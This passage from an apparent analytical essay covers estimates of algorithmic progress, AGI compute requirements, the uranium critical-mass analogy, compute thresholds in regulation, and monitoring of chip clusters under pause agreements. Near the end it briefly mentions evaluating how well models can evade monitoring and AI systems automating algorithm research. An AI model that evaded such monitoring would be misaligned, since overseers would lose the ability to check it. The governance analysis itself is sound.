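The rate of 3.0 times a year is itself uncertain, and several more recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, in this way:

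*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a given increase in computation buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they needed models of different sizes that someone had trained by the same method, and only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

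exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models. If *k* is small, extra computation explains little of the observed progress and better algorithms must explain the rest. Using the first two Llama families to estimate *k* gives algorithmic progress of 5 and 4 times a year, but using Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and are suspicious of the result, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no algorithmic progress and 50 would reduce the compute requirement 300-million-fold in five years.

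The answer also depends on which models are counted. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9 times a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less computation later models need to match a capability that an earlier model had reached, and its estimates run from 16 to 60 times a year.

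The main difficulty with such a figure is choosing which models to include. Developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The small model needs little training compute, but somebody had to train the larger one first. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason. A catch-up rate helps judge how soon a less well-equipped developer can copy something that exists, but it is a poor guide to AGI because there is no AGI to copy yet.

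Small experiments give much lower rates. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best openly published training method and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 over the whole period, and better training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

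Part of the gap may exist because Patel and Han used public methods and fairly easy tests, and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The size of the experiment probably matters too, because their largest training runs used less than a millionth of the computation that goes into a leading model, and some improvements hardly help at such a small scale.

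### Gains that appear only at large scale

An improvement is scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of the computation in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. This design might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

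Hans Gundlach and colleagues found strong evidence for such effects in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach's group tested the main innovations in small models and found that these accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from one change, replacing an older kind of network called an LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation.

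This makes it harder to separate the fall in AGI's compute requirement from the growth in the supply of compute. If companies had not bought more chips, the transformer would have saved them much less computation, and researchers would have measured slower algorithmic progress. A slowdown in chip spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept having equally good ideas.

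Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small from one year to the next. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. If it had tested the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, it might have found a gain of 2.5. He wants to know whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, and a bias of this size does not change his answer much.

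Even this bias is large in a forecast that runs over decades. With his invented numbers, it would reach a factor of about 24 over eleven years, so his argument is compatible with Gundlach's results. Most estimates of AGI's requirement are also for training runs far larger than any so far. The savings at 10³⁰ FLOP or more could be greater than anyone can measure now, and a single yearly rate doesn't show this. Ho and colleagues assumed the rate is the same at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

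The yearly estimates are for different things, which explains much of their spread:

| Source | Fall in computation needed, per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 1.2 to 1.4 times | A transformative model |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | Small models, pretraining only |
| Epoch AI's figures, used by Crox | 3.0 times | Leading models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | The most capable models |
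| Ho and colleagues | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | Models with the best algorithms |
| Scher | 16 to 60 times | Catching up with an existing capability |

All of these rates are higher than the one Cotra assumed, except at the very bottom of one range. The price of using AI has fallen faster than most of them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. But this is the price customers pay to run a finished model, and it can fall without any change in the computation needed to train one.

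### What leading models really use

Most of these estimates require knowing how much computation went into each model, which companies often keep secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that were the most capable of their time, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

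*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, and that total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. He thinks a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

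In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the limit of 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of this kind, wrote that he had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now considers what would have to be true if that estimate was four times too high, such as fewer chips and slower but more precise arithmetic. He also notes that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

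If outsiders have overestimated training compute, they have also underestimated algorithmic progress, because a model that reached the same capability with less compute must have used better methods. Suppose Epoch AI's figures were four times too high for the models at the end of the five years and correct for those at the start. Training compute would then have grown 2.7 times a year instead of 3.6, and algorithms would have improved 4.0 times a year instead of 3.0. Effective compute would have grown just as fast. This is only an illustration, since Kaplan was describing one company's models from 2026, but it shows that a fourfold error is enough to change which factor appears to have contributed more. Alexander and Kaplan disagree on this point. Alexander writes that the improvement in AI since 2020 "really has come from compute", while Kaplan writes that it came mostly from algorithms.

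The disclosure allows a rough comparison with Cotra's anchors, though it gives no figure for AGI. Her requirements assume 2020 methods, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 has to be adjusted for six years of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew 3 times a year, the run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, and if it grew 6 times a year, to about 5 × 10³⁰. Both are above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ and below the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹. On these numbers, companies have passed the lowest of her anchors without producing AGI and have not reached any of the others.

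### A sharp turn in 2026

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who two weeks earlier had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these data for METR, where Cotra now works. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Scaling laws suggest that the fall should have slowed, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computation than the last.

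Several people doubt that this shows a lasting change. Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this unlikely, but possible because OpenAI concedes that its code sample was small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

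gw (2026) raises a more specific objection in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, and its president described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problem, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used computing power it could not exploit before. The loss would fall steeply for a while and then return to roughly its old rate of decline.

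Anthropic's figures, as reported by 机器之心, give this explanation some support, though a few months of data from two companies are too little to settle the matter. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.043 a year. The two companies' loss levels can't be compared because they use different test data, but Anthropic's rate of improvement only about doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. If OpenAI's acceleration had come from new methods available to the whole industry, one would expect Anthropic's to be closer to sevenfold.

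Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as the capability of the best open-weight models overall. METR found no comparable acceleration in capability when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster.

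### Was any of this sudden?

The change of question in early 1940 alone would have cut the estimated critical mass by a factor of about 870. If algorithmic progress cuts AGI's compute requirement by a factor of 3 each year, the same reduction takes just over six years. At a factor of 6 each year, it takes nearly four. Even at the fastest credible rates, the requirement falls steadily over years.

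The nearest thing to a sudden change was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Companies trained these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast, and dates the change to April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar increase, from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year. Their method detected accelerations that weren't there in 38% of simulated cases, on average, but METR's measurements of task length also show a faster trend from 2024.

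Alexander thinks this was probably too small to show up on the scale of Cotra's model, which seems too dismissive. With the average value of *k*, the extra 0.337 points a year are equivalent to multiplying training compute by about seven each year, which would be a factor of more than 50 over two years. Still, this changed the rate of improvement, and doubling that rate doesn't make models immediately better, so forecasters had time to see the new trend and adjust.

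The acceleration may not even be repeatable for the industry as a whole. In a recent comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist looks at the companies separately and finds that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, once each and by about a factor of two. Anthropic's acceleration could then be the same change OpenAI had already gone through, rather than a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

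Kaplan's disclosure on 4 December changed outsiders' estimates overnight, in Nesov's case by a factor of perhaps four. But it corrected their beliefs about existing models. Anthropic already knew the true figures, and the models had not become any easier to train.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that timelines based on steady progress were too long, because researchers would probably find a new approach to AI long before the existing one led to AGI in the 2050s. Alexander judges that no such new approach had appeared by 2026. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but so far this is because the existing approach has improved faster than Cotra's model allowed for.

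## What does the critical mass revision imply for AGI's compute requirement?

The computation needed for a given AI capability has fallen steadily since 2020, but it has not dropped in a single step as the estimated mass of a uranium bomb did in 1940. The uranium case suggests that a sudden drop is still possible, and that people should allow for it now. The argument has three steps:

1. Experts' estimates of what a technology requires can fall by orders of magnitude when someone considers a different design.
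2. Estimates of AGI's compute requirement assume particular designs.
3. People should therefore put more probability on a requirement far below those estimates.

The first two steps are true. Physicists associated a uranium bomb with tons of material until Frisch asked about the pure isotope, and that change of question alone lowered the estimate by a factor of about 870. Cotra's figures are for models trained with 2020 methods, and the AI Futures Model extrapolates from the systems companies are building today. But the third step doesn't follow from the other two. A large fall in an estimate may be possible but still rare, and forecasters may already have allowed for it. The argument also needs the premise that large falls are more likely than current forecasts imply, and a single case from 1940 cannot establish that.

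### Who has argued something like this?

Ord comes close to the first step when he lists cases in which a wartime project got a technical question wrong and never revisited it, though none of the questions was very hard on a second look. The Americans assumed that a uranium-235 bomb should use slow neutrons. British and German physicists mismeasured how well graphite works as a moderator and ruled it out for reactors. The British learned of their mistake from the Americans, but the Germans never found out and came to depend on a single supply of heavy water, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

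Ord recommends rechecking such assumptions, and thinks most projects would have gained a lot from knowing about more of the routes to a bomb. He also gives little weight to confident dismissals by experts. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, at most a few days before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. But Ord draws no conclusion about AGI's compute requirement, and he warns against relying too heavily on one case.

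Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's report is closer to the second and third steps. He expected a new approach to AI to make her calculation irrelevant. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares this with aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. Yudkowsky has also suggested that a human-level AGI could run on a home computer from 1995, if people knew how to write the program. Such a computer performed at most about 10⁸ operations per second, ten million times fewer than Joe Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But Yudkowsky bases his case on the history of AI and on how little we can learn about programs from the brain, rather than on uranium.

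*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, directly compares limits on computing hardware with limits on uranium. Engineers can handle uranium safely because they know from the field of criticality safety how much they may bring together. The essay calls for a similar rule for computers, which would use a machine's design, speed, memory and running time to determine whether an AGI could emerge on it.

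No such rule exists, so the author looks for limits on either side. A Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, is almost certainly safe because it performs only about 25,000 operations per second and has too little memory for a normal adult vocabulary. One of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2023, which performs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, is almost certainly unsafe. These limits differ by a factor of 2.4 trillion, whereas the limits of the critical mass range that Arthur Compton's committee gave for uranium-235 in November 1941 differed by a factor of 50.

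The three-step argument combines points these writers made separately, for different purposes. None of them derives a probability for AGI from the uranium estimates.

### Could anyone calculate or measure it?

Once Frisch had chosen pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, the critical mass was a fixed physical quantity. Physicists could measure the cross sections years before anyone had enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and each better measurement could bring their estimate closer to the true value of 46 kilograms.

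AGI researchers can also measure some things in advance. Kaplan writes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But such forecasts apply to methods that researchers already have, and nobody can measure how much computation an undiscovered method will need.

The uranium estimates had the same weakness before Frisch's question, when nobody knew which method to do the calculation for. But Frisch had only four combinations of isotope and neutron speed to check, whereas nobody has a list of the possible designs for an AGI. A design that needs much less compute may exist, but researchers can't confirm this or rule it out by elimination. The uranium case is therefore a good reason to expect surprises from new designs, though it doesn't help much in estimating how large they will be.

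AGI may also have no sharp threshold. Nine-tenths of a critical mass won't explode, but a model trained with nine-tenths of the computation is usually almost as good. AI systems already do some human work well and other work badly, so the compute requirement depends partly on which tasks a forecaster includes in the definition of AGI. If someone found a way to train models with much less computation, other researchers would probably see small models improve before anyone built an AGI. No laboratory experiment in 1940 could have given a similar warning, because a small piece of uranium-235 can't sustain a chain reaction.

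That warning might not come in time, because some of the scale-dependent algorithms Davidson describes worsen the results of small training runs. A researcher who tested such a method in a small run could reject it, and its value would become clear only when a company tried it at full scale.

Davidson also discusses a threshold that more closely resembles a chain reaction. Suppose AI systems take over research on better algorithms while the number of chips stays roughly constant. In many models, the outcome then depends on *r*, which a forecaster can estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1, but above 1 each improvement speeds up the search for the next enough that progress accelerates. Similarly, a chain reaction in uranium grows only if each generation of neutrons is larger than the one before.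 But *r* is a ratio of two growth rates rather than an amount of computation, so it doesn't provide an equivalent of critical mass for AGI.

### Do estimates usually fall?

The bomb is famous because it worked within six years of looking impossible. Historians write far less about projects that turned out to be harder than expected or that everyone abandoned. The best-known example of a revised estimate is therefore likely to be one that was revised downward.

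Even within the bomb project, estimates moved in both directions. The estimated critical mass fell and then rose again as physicists corrected it, while separating the isotopes cost about forty times what the British had forecast. Someone who studied only the wartime cost of separation would conclude that such estimates usually rise.

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA encryption has also fallen sharply, and more recently. RSA protects much of the world's internet traffic, and its security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. A quantum computer with enough qubits, its basic units of information, could factor them quickly. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking a typical RSA key would take about a billion qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney lowered it to under a million in 2025.

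The qubit estimate is a better comparison for AGI than the critical mass, because it depends on the algorithm and on how the machine corrects its errors. The assumed quality of the qubits hardly changed. Researchers found ways to do the arithmetic with fewer qubits and to store idle data more compactly. Gidney also accepted a slower attack, which would take just under a week instead of eight hours.

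The estimate fell by a factor of a thousand in 13 years, an average factor of about 1.7 a year. It fell in several steps, none as large as the drop in the critical mass estimate when the question changed in 1940. The task stayed the same, which made progress easy to measure. Nobody has built a machine large enough to test any of these figures, so the true number could still be higher.

Early estimates can also be too low. In 1950, calculations by Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that Edward Teller's early design for a thermonuclear bomb would be much harder to make work than he had hoped. AI also began with a large underestimate. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, said that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer.

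These cases weren't chosen at random, so they don't show how often estimates rise or fall, but they do suggest when to expect each. An estimate falls when someone finds a better method, and rises when a method works less well than people hoped. If a method is already known to work, the resources it needs are an upper limit, which new discoveries can only lower. The quantum algorithm for factoring has been mathematically proven to work, and most revisions since have lowered the estimated resources needed to break codes with it. No method has yet produced an AGI, so an estimate based on present methods could be too low as well as too high.

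The evidence that present methods will be enough for AGI has become much stronger since 2020, because models trained with them have kept improving. This makes a very large upward revision less likely than when Cotra wrote. It makes a downward one more likely only by increasing the number of people looking for methods that need less compute.

### How much should the probability change?

To see how much the argument could change a forecast, suppose a forecaster's median for AGI's training compute is 10²⁹ FLOP. The forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The forecaster therefore gives a 16% chance that the requirement is below 10²⁷ FLOP, which is one standard deviation below the median.

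Now suppose that the forecaster reads about Frisch and Peierls, and adds a 10% chance that a new design will lower the requirement by a factor of a thousand. In that case the curve moves to 10²⁶, and 69% of it lies below 10²⁷. The new probability is

0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 69% ≈ 21%.

The forecaster then remembers the thermonuclear bomb, and adds an equal chance of a thousandfold rise. This moves the centre to 10³², and only 0.6% of the curve is still below 10²⁷. The probability becomes

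0.8 × 16% + 0.1 × 69% + 0.1 × 0.6% ≈ 20%.

The two changes don't cancel out. The chance of a low requirement was only 16% to begin with, so a rise can reduce it by at most 16 percentage points, but a fall can increase it by more, because it can turn many middling requirements into low ones. Uncertainty in both directions therefore makes an unusually low requirement more likely. It also makes an unusually high one more likely and leaves the median unchanged.

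Even so, the effect is small. The forecaster went from 16% to 20%. Including only the chance of a fall lowers the median from 10²⁹ to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a year of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year.

The effect depends heavily on how confident the forecaster was at the start. The table repeats the calculation for other spreads, with the median still at 10²⁹ FLOP. All the numbers are invented.

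| Spread (orders of magnitude) | Chance below 10²⁷ FLOP | With a 10% chance of a thousandfold fall | With an equal chance of a rise as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 21% | 20% |
| 4 | 31% | 34% | 32% |

The argument matters most for forecasters who are sure of AGI's compute requirement to within about a factor of ten. They should raise their probability of a very low requirement from almost zero to about 10%, if they accept a 10% chance that a new design will reduce the compute needed that far. The argument changes little for forecasters whose estimates already span many orders of magnitude.

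Cotra's distribution was wide, but not because it allowed for future inventions, so a forecaster could reasonably add some chance of a breakthrough to her model. Adding another 10% for a breakthrough to a distribution that already includes possible new designs would count them twice.

The 10% is a guess. The uranium case shows that the figure shouldn't be zero, but is equally compatible with 1% or 30%. Uncertainty about the compute requirement is a reason to take low values seriously as well as high ones. Alexander similarly criticizes people who reject AI forecasts because they are uncertain, then act as if AGI were certainly far away.

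### What would a lower requirement do to compute thresholds?

Several governments have used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did the US government's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

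If a new design made training a thousand times more efficient, a company could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²³ FLOP. That is about what the largest training runs used in 2020, and far below all these thresholds. Regulators would not automatically know that such a model existed.

Ordinary progress has the same effect, only more slowly. An older forecast by the think tank CNAS has the cost of training a model of a given capability falling by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. Two rates that Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, quotes give nearly the same result. The computation needed falls about threefold each year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much of it. Over five years that comes to

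(3 × 1.3)⁵ ≈ 900.

A threshold is written in FLOP rather than dollars, so only the factor of 3 affects it. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of ten about every two years. A sudden breakthrough would leave regulators no time to adjust, but they have to keep lowering the threshold even if none comes.

Lowering the threshold would also add to the number of models regulators have to oversee, which is already growing as companies train more large models. Kumar and Manning estimate that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it keeps the number manageable but leaves increasingly capable models below it.

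Kaplan's disclosure showed that a rule covering only individual models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

Defenders of thresholds usually argue that thresholds were only ever a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using them to find models that may be risky and deserve a closer look. Tests of each model would then help determine what precautions its developer must take. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

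This is a good answer to gradual progress, provided that regulators do update the thresholds. It is a weaker answer to a sudden fall in the compute requirement, because a model trained with less compute than the threshold would never be flagged for further review. Regulators could reduce this gap by covering companies as well as models, so that a company that has trained one very large model would have to report its smaller ones too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state has to make. But a company-based rule would still miss a newcomer that had never trained a large model.

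Another possibility is to limit something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that each company commit to limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more computation, so a limit on loss would automatically allow less computation as training became more efficient.

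Kaplan welcomes the proposal but sees three drawbacks. One, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), is that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can raise capability without changing the loss and brings its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work.

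Such tests would detect a capable model however little computation it used, but only if its developer took part. Proposals for international agreements still rely on compute thresholds because chips and data centres are hard to hide, which makes the thresholds easier to check without the developer's cooperation.

### Can monitoring large clusters still work?

An agreement to slow down AI has to deal with countries and companies that may cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes several ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. AI 2040's *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public.

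As backslashN explains, *Plan A* accepts public research, even though anyone could use a new algorithm, because every cluster large enough to exploit it would be monitored. Kaplan's figures seem to weaken that assumption. The worry, for backslashN, is that if leading models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored computing may soon be enough to train a dangerous model, or may be already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects are easier than *Plan A* assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

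Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0, a stronger model than most of the models Kaplan described, may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If this year's better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a covert project would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successor.

It helps to convert this into chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. If a project gets 40% of that in practice and trains for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), then 10²⁶ FLOP takes

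10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A government would struggle to hide a data centre of that size from inspectors tracking chips. If the requirement fell a thousandfold, the same project would need 29 chips, which would fit in a small room. Nesov is therefore right about the present, but a sudden fall like the one in 1940 would defeat this sort of monitoring.

Steady progress would also defeat it after a few years. Suppose inspectors could reliably find any unregistered cluster of more than 1,000 H100s. The compute requirement would have to fall by a factor of 29 before a cluster of 1,000 could complete the training in 100 days. That would take about three years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, and less than two if it fell by a factor of 6. Training for longer would let a project start sooner.

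Monitoring would also have to cover far more than the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest belongs to organisations that don't train leading models today but could if training became cheap enough.

Secrecy would give only limited protection. Ord estimates from the bomb project that key ideas would leak to rivals within about two months to two years, even from a laboratory with the security of Los Alamos. Under *Plan A*, which includes publication, a new method would reach everyone at once. On Ord's estimate, a covert project would then get the method at most two years sooner than it would through a leak, but two years is a large part of the time that monitoring could gain.

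### Would limits on computing slow the search for better methods?

These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the usual rate under an agreement. They might not, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. To examine how much computation they need, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments.

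Most of the innovations took little compute. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2.5 million times less than 10²⁶, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check the result without training a model. Some of these still required many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model over many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

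Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits on computing. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips will not stop rival countries from finding better algorithms.

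Barnett's figures probably understate how much computation innovation takes. He counted only the experiments reported in each paper, so he left out failed attempts and most of the later work confirming that a method still helped in large models. He also had no data on the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or on training after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less computation would use it more carefully, so the limits might have blocked fewer innovations than he found.

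Innovations also contribute unequally to progress, so half of the innovations is not half of the progress. The transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues studied. A small group could have invented it well within Barnett's hardware limit, but only someone with a large cluster could have got the full benefit. This helps a monitoring scheme, because a covert project with few chips would gain less from published algorithms than a yearly factor of 3 or 6 suggests.

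Developing new methods also takes more and more compute. Barnett found that the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost no computation. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A limit at that level could slow progress, and leading models in 2025 used 10 to 100 times that much compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives computation a larger role. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought more computing power so that its faster researchers could test their ideas, and that this brings AI's share below half. He uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

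(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

By this formula, if research compute were cut to a tenth and labour stayed the same, the compute requirement for AGI would keep falling, but at about 35% of the previous rate. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements. They also describe a large company's research as a whole, and are little help in estimating the chance that somebody has an unusually good idea.

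Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research compute directly. Companies would log what they use their chips for, and auditors would check how much goes into making AI more capable. In their example, this share drops from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Tadepalli's formula implies that such a cut would slow software progress to a little under 60% of its former rate. Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheaters could get around simple logs, but think additional checks could keep the error to about 6%.

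Unlike a limit on individual training runs, a limit of this kind addresses what causes the compute requirement to fall. It would still do little about the discoveries that take the least compute. Barnett thinks that limits on computing probably have to be combined with other measures, such as laws, to manage algorithmic progress. But any restriction on research delays the benefits of AI along with the risks, and ideas are much harder for inspectors to track than chips.

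How strict the rules should be depends partly on what people mean by a conservative assumption. Ord writes that scientists confused two meanings of the word in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord has noticed the same misunderstanding between AI researchers, who call it conservative to expect slow progress, and safety experts, who call it conservative to prepare for fast progress.

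The same range of critical mass estimates can inform both production plans and safety limits. An engineer planning a separation plant should worry about the highest plausible critical mass, because the plant may turn out too small, while someone storing uranium-235 should worry about the lowest, because too much in one place could start a chain reaction. A compute threshold is a safety limit, like a limit on stored uranium, so its designers should pay more attention to the low end of the range of estimates for AGI's compute requirement than to the median.

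Regulators can't simply adopt the lowest figure anyone has suggested, though. The only machine that *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* describes as almost certainly safe is a Commodore 64, and a limit at that level would rule out nearly all modern computing. Physicists could make the safe limit for uranium less restrictive by measuring the cross sections. Until researchers have a similar measurement for AGI, regulators have to weigh an uncertain danger against the known drawbacks of each stricter limit.
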